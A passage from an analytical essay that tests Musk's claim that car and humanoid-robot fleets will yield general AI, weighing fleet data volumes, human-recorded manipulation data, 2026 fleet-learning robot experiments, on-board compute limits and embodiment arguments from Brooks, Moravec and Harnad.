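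Training on driving can also reduce a model's ability to answer causal questions. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about street scenes, for example whether a car would still have moved off if the light had been red. Models fine-tuned for driving scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general-purpose models built on the same language models. Some of the loss may reflect a weaker ability to answer questions rather than a weaker understanding of causes, and its size depended on the design of the later stages of training. Still, if driving data taught causal understanding, one would hope to see higher scores. How well the models answered also did not correlate significantly with how well they planned a path through the altered scene.

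### Volume and information

Musk's case rests heavily on volume. For illustration, suppose that 10 million cars each drive for an hour a day and store 2 megabytes a second:

10,000,000 cars × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 72 petabytes a day

According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun estimates that all the text on the internet totals roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, or 0.1 petabytes. On these figures, the imaginary fleet would record about 700 times that much every day.

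*Physical AI* observes that robot trajectories are so correlated that much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data. It adds that even with text, training on the same data more than about four times brings rapidly diminishing returns. Counting hours or frames hides this repetition, because it treats recordings of the same place and the same task as independent.

A statistical formula gives a rough idea of how much information is lost when samples are correlated. If n samples have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent samples for estimating an average. With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand recordings of one road are worth about 91 independent ones, and a million are worth about 100. A network learns much more than an average, so the formula does not apply literally to a fleet.

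Experiments on selecting data also show that a dataset can be less useful than its size suggests. *Physical AI* describes CUPID, a method that estimates how much each demonstration helped or harmed a trained robot's performance. On a simulated benchmark, training on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen by this method, was enough to match the best results. Some of the discarded demonstrations may have been harmful rather than redundant.

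A large fleet has an advantage with rare events. Suppose one minute in every thousand hours contains something the model cannot yet handle. The imaginary fleet would record 10,000 such minutes a day, while a fleet of 1,000 cars would record one. Those minutes would take up 1.2 terabytes, or one part in 60,000 of the larger fleet's daily data. The company would still have to find them and work out what the car should have done.

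### A child's eyes and a language model's text

LeCun argues that text contains too little information for learning how the world works. In the version The Next Web reported, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through vision alone. That is as much data as all the text on the internet, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read.

*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) describes an earlier version of the comparison that favoured the child much more. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has two optic nerves, each with a million fibres, and each fibre carries 10 bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, against 10¹³ for a large language model's training text, and LeCun put the ratio at 50. The later figure of 10¹⁴ bytes, for the same waking hours, implies that each fibre carries only about one byte a second. The child's lead therefore depends heavily on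 an uncertain estimate of how much data a nerve fibre carries.

The choice of unit matters even more. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, whereas GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Measured in words, GPT-3's training data is thousands of times larger than what the child has heard. Bytes of vision and text are also hard to compare, because a few bytes of text can state a law of motion while millions of bytes of visual data may show only a blank wall.

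A commenter in the forum discussion *data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on* objects that most visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve, and that seeing one's bedroom wall again teaches almost nothing. Only the second objection affects LeCun's calculation, because he counts the data that the optic nerve carries. According to Le, LeCun answers that a system needs redundancy to learn by predicting its own input.

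Some redundancy in video helps a network learn. Successive frames of a rolling ball are redundant because the ball keeps its shape and moves smoothly, and a network can learn both facts by predicting the next frame. Another trip down the same empty street also produces redundant data, but a network that already predicts the street well has little left to learn from it.

The comparison also weakens Musk's argument. At 10 million hours of driving a day, the imaginary fleet would match a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours in under three minutes. If the quantity of visual experience explained children's intelligence, a much smaller fleet would have been enough long ago. Children must owe their abilities largely to something else, such as how they learn, what they were born with or what they do. A child spends much of the day grabbing, dropping and stacking things, which produces the kinds of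 data that cars collect least.

### What each source leaves out

Text rarely contains the force, contact and timing of a physical action. A recipe may tell the cook to knead until the dough is smooth, but it does not record the pressure of each push or how the dough's resistance changed. Video adds motion and some timing but still leaves out force. Even a robot's log can miss important events if its sensors are too slow. *Physical AI* notes that some force sensors take thousands of readings a second, and that reducing these to video frame rate can hide the moment when an object slips or strikes something.

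A fleet can record only what its sensors measure. Cars don't normally handle objects, so they provide almost no data on how to do it. Humanoids could provide a great deal, depending on how their hands are designed. At AI Day, a Tesla engineer said the company would reduce the sensing and wiring in Optimus's hands and feet, because weight there makes them harder to move. A lighter hand with fewer sensors may work better but provide poorer data about touch.

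Interaction data also covers events that people rarely write down. People report a broken glass, but not the thousands of times a glass stayed where they put it. They seldom describe how they shift a bag to free a hand, or how two strangers avoid each other in a doorway. Internet video captures some of this, though it favours events that someone thought worth filming. A robot fleet would record routine events roughly as often as they happen.

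Mathematics, law and history are largely absent from robots' recordings. Traffic footage doesn't contain a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the terms of a contract or the causes of the First World War. People also write out their reasoning step by step, including the options they rejected and what would have happened otherwise, whereas a robot's log contains only the action taken and its result. A humanoid in an office could capture some of this knowledge by filming documents and recording conversations, but it would then be learning from language, and developers can get far more of that from the internet.

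## How much data fleets collect, and other ways to collect it

Car fleets already cover far more road than film crews could, but humanoid fleets barely exist. Musk's first premise, that fleets will hold the largest store of data that isn't on the internet, is therefore well supported for driving but still a forecast for handling objects. Developers have also found ways to record people handling objects without deploying robots.

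### Cars

Tesla's total deliveries passed 10 million cars in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026), which drew on the company's quarterly update. That total includes scrapped cars and early models without the cameras needed for self-driving. Active subscriptions to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software are a closer guide to how many cars drive themselves. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla reported 1.48 million active subscriptions at the end of June, and there were 1.74 million three months later.

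People still do most of the driving. Tesla says its American customers manually drive more than 30 billion miles a year, in over three million cars. Electrek reported in May 2026 that FSD's total since launch, as shown on Tesla's safety page, had passed 10 billion miles, more than the 6 billion Musk had once indicated would be enough.

Very few of these miles were driverless. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had covered nearly two million miles without a supervisor by the end of September, eight times the total three months earlier. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size, but DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put it at 4,000 cars in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. Tesla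 had registered 803 robotaxis in Texas by then. Together, the two companies had roughly 5,000 vehicles that were autonomous in the sense of needing no supervision, compared with the tens or hundreds of millions of autonomous vehicles Musk spoke of in 2022.

A robotaxi records more than a private car because it drives for most of the day. Tesla's American cars average about 10,000 miles a year. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. That is more than 50,000 miles a year per car, even when divided across its whole present fleet. A robotaxi fleet could therefore record as much as a fleet of private cars about five times its size.

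A fleet's mileage doesn't measure how much data it uploads or how much of that data is used in training. A car can drive for an hour and send nothing back, and a company can discard most of what it receives. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page advertised a talk on how the company "curates" a dataset from its millions of cars, which implies that it selects which data to include.

Public figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its driving data Tesla selects for training. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, gave a total of 12 billion FSD miles and said that training had used more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with over 300 lifetimes, or about 900,000 miles each. If Elluswamy counted lifetimes in the same way, Tesla trained on more than 900 million miles.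 That would be less than a tenth of its FSD miles, and a much smaller share of all the miles its cars have driven. The estimate is loose because the two companies may define a lifetime differently, but it suggests that the headline mileage could be a misleading measure of training data.

The first premise holds up well for driving. Only a fleet could record billions of miles of traffic together with the wheel and pedal movements. It is less clear that the largest dataset is the most useful, since Waymo runs a much bigger driverless service than Tesla with data from a small fraction of the miles.

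### Humanoid robots

Tesla has nothing comparable for Optimus. On the company's earnings call of 21 October 2026, Musk said that Tesla would have to make 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots to get the training data it needed. In Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, he contrasts this with the cars, where Tesla had a "vast fleet" to learn from. The robots would practise a wide range of tasks at what he called an Optimus Academy, and Tesla would use the recordings to improve the model that controls them. He called the practice self-play, apparently meaning that the robots would attempt tasks themselves, not that they would compete with one another.

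Stanciuc reports Elluswamy as saying that the robots would first learn by watching people. Elluswamy had already said in July that some of the data would come from workers at Tesla's factory, whom he described as a "broad fleet of humans" (PYMNTS, *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching*, 2026). Business Insider, citing people familiar with the matter, has also reported that trainers at the Fremont factory in California wore helmets with cameras to record tasks for Optimus.

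This is a big change from the 2022 argument, in which the data came almost free because customers buy cars to travel and Tesla gets recordings as a by-product. Robots in an academy earn nothing while they practise. If each cost $25,000 to build, 20,000 would cost $500 million, before space, supervision and repairs. The academy would at least produce data on the robots' own attempts, including the failures that recordings of skilled operators mostly lack. But a carmaker could build such a training school without having any customers for its robots.

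Tesla has only just begun to make the robots in volume. Its October shareholder letter described the robots coming off the new line in Fremont as its first of production quality. Musk said most of the equipment for making a million robots a year was in place, but that output would rise slowly at first. Tesla plans to begin deliveries to other companies at the end of 2027. Musk said a rate of 20,000 robots a week, enough to fill the whole academy in a week, was at least a year away, and ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) gives it as an aim for the end of 2027. A headline in TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* refers to production ramping up "to hit 20,000 robots a week", which is easy to misread as a rate already reached.

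The research firm Omdia estimated that makers worldwide shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, with two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, well ahead of the rest. These robots do not form a single fleet for collecting data, because the makers compete, the robots have different bodies, and a university that buys a Unitree robot for research has no obvious reason to send its recordings back. Even if all 13,000 had shared their data, the fleet would have been about as large as the one Musk wants for his academy.

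### Collecting data without a robot fleet

The main objection to the first premise is that a developer can gather a great deal of data on handling objects without deploying robots. The largest example here is the pretraining set for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a vision-language-action model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes more than 100,000 hours of data on people handling objects in homes, shops, offices and factories, and outdoors.

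The people used a handheld gripper called the Universal Manipulation Interface, which looks like the end of a robot arm with a handle. Someone holds it and does an ordinary job, such as putting cups on a shelf, using only the gripper's two fingers to pick things up. Cameras record the views from the gripper and the person. Software works out how the gripper moved and when it opened or closed, so each recording contains actions as well as images. A robot with a similar gripper can learn to follow the same kind of path.

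Describing so many recordings by hand would have taken too long, so Xiaomi cut them into clips of equal length and had a vision-language model describe how the gripper and the objects changed in each clip. This took about two weeks for the whole set. The network then learned to produce the movements that would lead from the first state of the scene to the described one.

The advantages of such devices over the usual alternative, teleoperation, are mostly practical. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely, which the Xiaomi team calls slow, costly and limited by the number of robots available. It also tends to produce many similar recordings of a few tasks in a few places. With a handheld gripper, a person can walk into a stranger's kitchen and start recording at once. Because people are more skilled than robots, a company can also record difficult tasks years before any robot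 could do them.

But a robot can't always copy the movements of a person holding the gripper. The person can lean, step sideways or twist an elbow to reach the back of a cupboard, while a robot arm following the same path might hit the door or run out of reach. The recordings contain the gripper's movement but no motor commands or mistakes made by the robot itself, and a standard gripper doesn't measure how hard the person pushed. Recordings from a two-fingered gripper also show little about how to use a five-fingered hand like the one Tesla is developing.

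Xiaomi also needed robots. After pretraining, its team adapted the model with about 10,000 hours of further data, including over 7,200 hours from its own robots. Those robot recordings supplied 85% of the examples drawn during this second stage of training. But a hundred robots working ten hours a day would record 7,200 hours in just over a week. The experiment suggests that a company needs some robots to adapt a model but can postpone a large fleet until after it has a working product.

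Cameras worn on the head or chest are cheaper still, and they let people use their own hands. Ego4D, a public dataset released by Meta and a group of universities in 2021, contains 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in nine countries. A company could collect more than that in a day by giving cameras to 500 of its factory workers for an eight-hour shift. The workers would be doing real jobs, so the recordings would include interruptions, awkward objects and recoveries from small mistakes.

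However, video of a hand is less similar to a robot's own data than a recording of a gripper's path is. Software has to estimate the position of each finger, often while the hand or the object hides it, and then find an equivalent movement for a machine with different joints. The video also doesn't record force.

Tesla's plans reflect both sides of this dispute. The company plans to start by watching workers, because people are available now and Optimus robots are not, and to have the robots practice afterwards, because watching is not enough. Only robots can supply records of their own attempts, with their own commands and sensor readings. The first premise is much safer if it is limited to that kind of data. It may well be false as a claim about all physical data the internet lacks, since people vastly outnumber robots and will for a long time.

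### The gap between robot data and text

In 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the gap between robot data and language data at 100,000 years, the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. At 240 words a minute, day and night, that comes to about 877 million hours and 12.6 trillion words. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours, one of the largest collections of its kind, amount to a little over 11 years. By this measure, the collection would need to be nearly 9,000 times larger to match the language data.

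The obvious reply is that deployment would close the gap, since robots can record in parallel. Goldberg largely agrees. He argues for using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they collect data while they work. The arithmetic depends almost entirely on how many there are:

| Collectors | Hours recorded per day | Time to reach 877 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 robots, 10 hours a day each | 200,000 | 12 years |
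| 1 million robots, 10 hours a day each | 10 million | 3 months |
| 100,000 people with cameras, 8 hours a day each | 800,000 | 3 years |

An academy of the size Musk described would overtake Xiaomi's dataset on its first day, but would need over a decade to match the text. A million robots would need only a few months. But customers won't buy a million robots that can't yet do much, and the robots can't do much until they have the data. Recordings of people are one way around this problem, and they could also shrink the advantage of whoever deploys first.

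Hours are probably the wrong unit. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the 30 billion miles that Americans drive in Teslas each year take a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By Goldberg's measure, Tesla's cars already exceed a language model's entire training text every year, even without counting FSD. Nobody thinks this has given them the breadth of a language model. That is partly because most of the footage never reaches the training set and partly because so much of it is repetitive. Goldberg's figure shows how little data robots have for handling objects, but reaching it would not guarantee the results that text produced.

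### Limits on pooling data

A fleet's data can be used to train the shared model only if the company can gather it in one place. Bandwidth is the simplest obstacle. A car that stores 2 megabytes a second accumulates 7.2 gigabytes in an hour of driving. Uploading that over a home connection at 10 megabits a second would take about an hour and 36 minutes, longer than the drive. Companies therefore have to choose what to send, and the model is trained on much less than the fleet's cameras record.

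Privacy law further limits what data companies can collect and keep. In the European Union, recognisable faces count as personal data, and number plates usually do too. A company needs a legal basis for collecting them and may keep no more than its purpose requires. Humanoids will make compliance harder because they will film inside homes, where the owner's consent may not cover guests or children. Factories that hire robots may refuse to let recordings of their production lines leave the building.

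National rules can also split a fleet's data into separate pools. Since October 2021, Chinese rules have classed video of a car's surroundings as "important data" if it shows faces or number plates. Companies must store such data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. On an earnings call in January 2025, Musk said that China would not let Tesla take its training video out of the country, and that the American government would not let Tesla train in China. Tesla had a large fleet on Chinese roads, but he said it was working around the restrictions by using videos of Chinese streets it had found online.

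## How a fleet turns experience into a better model

Musk's second premise is that a fleet can turn its data into a better shared model, and the evidence for it is good. Tesla described its process for cars in 2022, and three experiments in 2026 measured how much robots improved by pooling their experience. In each case people chose the tasks in advance, and the machines became more reliable at them.

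### Tesla's process for cars

Tesla starts by looking for moments that its software may have handled badly. A driver supervising FSD may take over because the software made a mistake, or only because they changed their mind about the route. Tesla can also learn while people drive, using what it calls shadow mode. The software runs in the background and plans what it would do without controlling the car. If the plan differs greatly from what the driver does, the car can save a clip. It can also save clips of rare objects or situations that engineers have asked for.

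In the AI Day transcript by L0rdCha0s, an engineer uses one clip to explain the rest of the process. As a Tesla approached a turn, its network misclassified an empty, awkwardly parked car across its path as stopped in traffic. Engineers corrected the label and added the clip to a test set of 126 similar cases. They then requested more examples from the fleet, corrected the labels on 13,900 clips and retrained the same network, which then classified the car as parked. Tesla did the same for buses, curved roads and other difficult cases. The engineer said accuracy rose with every update but gave no figures.

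Only a large fleet can find thousands of such rare cases quickly. But Tesla's engineers had already decided that the network should distinguish parked cars from stopped ones. The extra clips made the network better at this but could not add a new distinction.

People could not label so much video by hand. For the network that finds lanes, Tesla wanted tens of millions of trips through perhaps a million junctions. Its software first reconstructed each car's path and the road surface from the car's cameras and motion sensors. It then aligned trips by different cars into one three-dimensional model of the place, and a person checked the result. The software could then label a new trip by matching it to this model, which took about half an hour of computing instead of several hours of human work. Pooling trips also improved the labels, because if rain hid the lane markings from one car, the labels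 could come from cars that had passed in clear weather.

Training one network, which estimates which parts of the space around the car are occupied, took 1.4 billion video frames and the equivalent of 100,000 hours on a single graphics processor. Tesla had 14,000 such processors, 4,000 of them for labelling.

Where real examples were scarce, Tesla used its labels to generate simulated streets. Software could build a complicated San Francisco junction in five minutes, compared with two weeks for an artist, and then vary the buildings, traffic and lane layout. Tesla could therefore train the network on junctions that don't exist, but only on variations that the engineers' rules could generate.

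Tesla has since removed some of these constraints. In 2024 it moved city driving to a single network that turns camera images into driving commands, so engineers no longer have to specify every intermediate category the network uses. In October 2025, Elluswamy described a neural network simulator trained on the fleet's recordings. Given a car's situation and its next action, the simulator generates the video that the car's cameras would record. Tesla can use it to replay an old near miss with new software, or to train the software by reinforcement learning.

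These changes strengthen Musk's case, because a network without fixed categories can learn anything that helps it drive. However, a learned simulator is likely to be least accurate where the fleet has the least data. Few drivers swerve hard on ice, for example, so the simulator is trained on few examples of what happens when someone does.

### Earlier robot fleets

Robot fleets began with simpler work. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported using up to 14 robot arms to make about 800,000 attempts at picking objects out of bins. They pooled the attempts to train a network to predict whether a grasp would succeed. Two years later, Google's QT-Opt system applied reinforcement learning to 580,000 attempts and grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. Later Google fleets learned several handling tasks at once and sorted waste in office buildings. *Learning while Deploying*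 (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that QT-Opt and its multi-task successor mostly learned short actions, largely from scratch.

Google DeepMind's AutoRT, presented in 2024, used AI models to choose tasks for robots. A vision-language model described what a robot could see, a language model suggested things to do there, and a further check rejected unsafe or impossible suggestions. Over seven months, the robots made 77,000 attempts at more than 6,000 different tasks. These tasks were far more varied than those of a grasping fleet, but the variety came from the language model, which was trained on internet text.

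The three systems from 2026 start with a vision-language-action model that can already do each task some of the time. All three used two-armed robots from AgiBot. The company sells robots and its researchers worked on all three systems, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

### Correcting robots while they work

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest of these systems. Each robot attempts its task with the current shared model, and a person takes over when the robot is about to fail. The robot uploads a recording of the attempt, including any correction by the person. A central computer trains the model on a mixture of new recordings and older demonstrations, then sends the updated model to the robots, usually within seconds or tens of seconds. Each task gets an equal share of the training so that improvement on one does not hold back the others.

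In the main experiment, ten robots shared one model. Four restocked grocery shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. After three hours, the model succeeded in 94% to 98% of trials, depending on the task.

A separate experiment, on shelf restocking alone, varied the number of robots:

| Robots | Time to reach 80% success | Total robot time used | Success after three hours |
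|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 minutes | 2.9 hours | 80.5% |
| 2 | 127 minutes | 4.2 hours | 88.7% |
| 4 | 72 minutes | 4.8 hours | 92.5% |

Pan and colleagues call this near-linear scaling, which is generous, because four robots reached the target 2.4 times as fast as one and so together needed about 65% more robot time. A company in a hurry would still accept the extra robot time. Whether the pattern holds for much larger fleets is still an open question, as Pan and colleagues note.

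Correcting the robots' mistakes during practice improved the model much more than adding demonstrations did. With pretraining on half the available data, 80 hours of additional demonstrations raised the model's score only from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. This supports Musk's emphasis on deployed machines.

However, models with more pretraining data performed better both before and after practice. Pan and colleagues conclude that practice mainly refined and specialised what the models had already learned. The test objects were also fairly familiar, because the base model had trained on all 40 and about 70% of them came up again during practice.

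### Estimating which actions lead to success

Copying corrections wastes much of what a robot records, because a failed attempt contains few actions worth copying. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one shared model on eight tasks, so that it could learn from failures too. Four tasks involved restocking shelves. The other four, which typically took three to five minutes each, were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

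The first stage used about 650 hours of existing recordings. Roughly half were demonstrations, and the rest were either attempts by earlier models or sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. In the second stage, 16 robots practised for four hours, producing about 60 hours of recordings. People could step in when a robot needed help. A central computer trained the model on a roughly equal mixture of old and new data and regularly sent the updated version back to the robots.

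The robots received a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. After several minutes of tea-making, one number at the end gives little indication of which movements helped. A separate network therefore estimates the value of each short sequence of movements, meaning how likely it is to lead to success. Training pushes that estimate towards a target:

y = r + γᴴ × V(next situation)

Here r is any reward received during the sequence, H is the sequence's length in time steps, V is the estimated value of the situation it leads to, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes earlier success worth slightly more. After many updates, credit for serving the tea spreads back to pouring it, and then to picking up the pot.

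The system calculates V in an unusual way. Suppose that half the recorded ways of gripping a teapot have a value of 0.9 and half have a value of 0.1. Their average, 0.5, would not show that a good grip exists. The network therefore learns the whole spread of values and uses a number towards the upper end. When the spread is very wide, it uses a lower number, because a high estimate might be a fluke. The robot's model then adjusts its movements to raise the estimated value, without moving too far from what it originally learned.

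The average score rose from 76% with demonstrations alone to 88% after the first stage and 95% after the second. About two thirds of the gain came before the 16 robots began practising, although some of the earlier recordings also came from robots running previous models. Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of robots, so their experiment does not measure how much each extra one contributed.

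The 95% also combines two kinds of score. The shelf restocking score is the proportion of successful attempts, while the score for the longer tasks is an average over steps, with half marks for a minor flaw or a single retry. The longer tasks averaged 91%. A robot with an independent 91% chance of completing each of six steps would finish the whole task only 57% of the time. The real figure could be higher, since a step with half marks still counts as done.

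During the second stage, Wang and colleagues froze the part of the model that processes images and language and updated only the part that produces movements, to make training efficient and preserve what the model already knew. Four hours of tea-making and shelf-stacking therefore could not have improved how the model processes images or language. A fleet meant to produce general intelligence would have to update that part as well, without damaging it.

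### Learning from 96 robots

Corrections are hard to scale, because someone has to be ready to take control of each robot. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, tested a method called Collective Experience Learning, in which robots improve by copying one another's successes. Experts were still necessary at the start. They supplied demonstrations and corrections for each of five tasks, which produced a separate starting model for each. After that, the method worked as follows:

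1. The robots attempt the task on their own, and an operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Successes go into a shared store. The model never copies the actions in a failure.
2. A network turns each camera image into a list of numbers describing the scene, and software adds the positions of the robot's joints. Similar moments then have similar numbers, even on different robots.
3. For each failure, software takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending just before the attempt did. It searches every stored success for the stretch that matches best, allowing the success to take up to twice as long. It keeps the ten closest matches and adds a second on either side.
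4. Training draws on those stretches more often, and the model learns to copy the actions in them. The updated model goes back to the robots.

Each short piece of a successful recording has a weight w, which determines how often training uses that piece. After a failure, the weight becomes 0.88w plus the fraction of the piece that falls within the matching stretches. If the lid keeps toppling off a phone box, examples of placing the lid properly gain weight, so training uses them more often. Once the problem stops, ten failures of other kinds reduce the weight to about 28% of its former value.

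Choosing the right examples was essential. With 16 robots packing phones into boxes, the full method raised the success rate from the starting model's 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the search and sampled all the successful recordings equally, training on them made the model worse, lowering its success rate to 64.2%.

The method also needed enough robots. This table gives success rates in percent, with each result based on 120 trials:

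| Task | Starting model | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| Folding clothes | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Charging a phone | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Packing a phone | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

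On every task, the smallest fleet ended up performing worse than the starting model. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets had too few successes to match the variety of their failures. Larger fleets did better, but the differences among the largest were small, with a gap of only four trials out of 120 between 64 and 96 robots on phone packing.

Each robot practised for the same length of time, so 96 robots collected about six times as much experience as 16. The experiment therefore cannot show whether 16 robots could have matched them by practising for longer. Some evidence suggests that having several robots helps in itself. In the earlier training stage, which used human corrections, using a single robot reduced success at stool assembly from 63% to under 2% when the researchers tested the model on other robots. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted to one robot's surroundings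 and one operator's habits. A handful of robots was enough to prevent this collapse, so the result supports using a fleet but not one with millions of robots.

Yu and colleagues ran all their final tests on two robots that had supplied no training data. This strongly supports the second premise, which requires experience from some machines to benefit others. But the test robots were the same hardware model as the rest and did the same tasks. Each task also had its own learned model, so the phone-packing model learned nothing from the robots assembling stools, and even a 98% success rate here is specialised competence.

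The robots also depended on people. In the 96-robot run, operators judged thousands of attempts, put the objects back after each one and watched for danger. All the robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. A robot in a customer's home might not need anyone to reset the scene, but it would need another way to tell whether it had succeeded. Pan and colleagues propose training models to make that judgement, which would remove one of the main obstacles to learning from a very large fleet.

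The run took about 660 robot-hours, for a two- to three-minute task that the starting model could already do 80% of the time. The result was impressive, since people remotely controlling the same kind of robot succeeded only 75% of the time. But by Chollet's standard, needing this much practice to perfect one familiar task is a sign of little intelligence.

### Practising on public roads

Reinforcement learning depends on trial and error, which is a serious obstacle to using it in cars. A robot that drops a phone lid wastes a few minutes, but a car that tries squeezing through a slightly smaller gap could kill someone who never agreed to take part in the experiment. Serious crashes are also so rare that a car would learn very slowly by waiting for them, and no company could cause them on purpose.

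Tesla has therefore relied on safer signals. At AI Day, an engineer described two small networks that scored candidate manoeuvres. One, trained on cases in which drivers took over from FSD, estimated how likely a manoeuvre was to make the driver intervene in the next few seconds. The other estimated how closely the manoeuvre resembled human driving. Both help to avoid bad decisions, but they also make the car less likely to try anything a person would not do.

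As a result, the largest part of Musk's proposed fleet has the least freedom to experiment. Its software can explore in simulation, where a crash does no damage, but what it learns there is only as good as the simulator. Humanoids would have more freedom at a training site such as the Optimus Academy, but they would lose much of it in a home with children or a factory with people working nearby. The learning method that Wang and colleagues used does not explicitly account for safety, and they say it would have to before robots could be deployed reliably.

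### What a machine can carry

A car's computer has to process video from several cameras and respond within a fraction of a second, using little power. In 2022, Tesla's lane-finding network had 75 million parameters, took just under 10 milliseconds to run and used 8 watts. All the networks in the car together had about a billion parameters. GPT-3, released two years earlier, had 175 billion. Tesla's in-car computers have improved since then, but a car still cannot carry a data centre's hardware.

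Developers can partly get around this by training a small network to reproduce the results of a slower system. Tesla did this for its planning software, which had taken 1 to 5 milliseconds to work out a path for each possible manoeuvre. That was too slow when there were more than a hundred interactions to consider. Engineers trained small networks on human driving and on the answers of slower programs that ran with no time limit, which cut the time to about a tenth of a millisecond. A small network can imitate a larger system well on a narrow job like this, but it has much less room for the knowledge a general system would need.

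Another option is to run the model in a data centre instead of on the robot. The 96 robots in the experiment by Yu and colleagues sent their camera images to a data centre and usually got instructions back within a quarter of a second. This worked because each reply covered about a second of movement and the site had a dedicated 30-gigabit connection. A car controlled this way would travel about seven metres in a quarter of a second at motorway speed, and it would have no driver if it lost its connection in a tunnel.

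These limits apply to what each machine can do alone, but the shared model could be much larger than any copy the machines carry. A robot could use a small network for quick movements and consult a large model in a data centre for decisions that can wait. Developers already have large models suited to those slower decisions, but they are language models whose knowledge comes mostly from the internet.

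## Whether acting well in the world requires general understanding

A robot can become much better at packing phones without learning anything else. Musk's third premise implies that this changes at a large enough scale, because doing well on everything a fleet records would require general understanding. The success of language models and a theorem published in 2025 both give the premise some support, but how much depends on how varied the machines' tasks are.

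### Why prediction might require understanding

Predicting the next piece of text takes more than grammar, which only narrows down what kind of word can come next. To continue "17 × 23 =" correctly, a language model needs arithmetic, and to continue an argument between two neighbours, it needs some idea of what each wants. Training favoured these abilities because they reduced the model's error, so developers did not have to teach them separately.

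The same reasoning applies to a network that predicts what a car's cameras will show next. It needs some physics to predict where a skidding van will go. It also needs to infer people's intentions, because a pedestrian who glances over her shoulder at the kerb probably intends to cross, and a driver who crawls past parked cars is probably looking for a space. A robot also has to predict the results of its own movements, such as whether a stack of plates will topple if it adds another. If understanding these things reduces its prediction error, a large enough network with enough data might learn them all.

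Training on prediction rewards understanding only as far as it reduces the error. Most vans carry on at the same speed and most pedestrians stay on the pavement, so a network can predict nearly all its data by assuming that things will continue as they are. Cases that require an understanding of people account for only a small part of the remaining error. Some of the rest comes from details such as fluttering leaves, which the network can't predict however much it understands. Reinforcement learning can give rare cases more weight by penalising collisions, but a car can avoid many collisions just by slowing down whenever something looks odd.

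### Arguments for starting with a body

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could sense their surroundings and move around in them, but far less time to get from there to language and expert knowledge. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part, so engineers should build simple but complete robots first and add abilities in layers. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, summarise another of his claims, that the world is its own best model. If so, a robot that keeps sensing and reacting would not need to learn an explicit representation of its surroundings.

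Musk can use the first of these arguments, although the time evolution took may reflect what helped animals survive more than what is difficult to build. The second argument counts against him, because if a robot can behave intelligently just by reacting, its good behaviour is not a sign of general understanding.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but lacked the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He explained that evolution had refined perception and movement over a very long time, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and seems hard only because people are not very good at it. His observation still holds, as AI systems now prove major theorems while robots struggle with housework. But this also shows that a system can reason well without physical skill, and it could be possible to develop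 physical skill without much reasoning.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad claims that symbols cannot get their meaning from other symbols alone. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. He argues that sensing things and sorting them into categories can connect symbols to the world. He concludes that a system needs some words grounded in perception and can build others from them. For example, someone who knows what horses and stripes look like can understand "zebra" from a description.

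Even if Harnad is right, a system needs only a basic stock of grounded words, and it might get these from captioned photographs instead of robots. Most definitions of AGI are also about what a system can do, so it might meet them even if its words lacked meaning in Harnad's sense.

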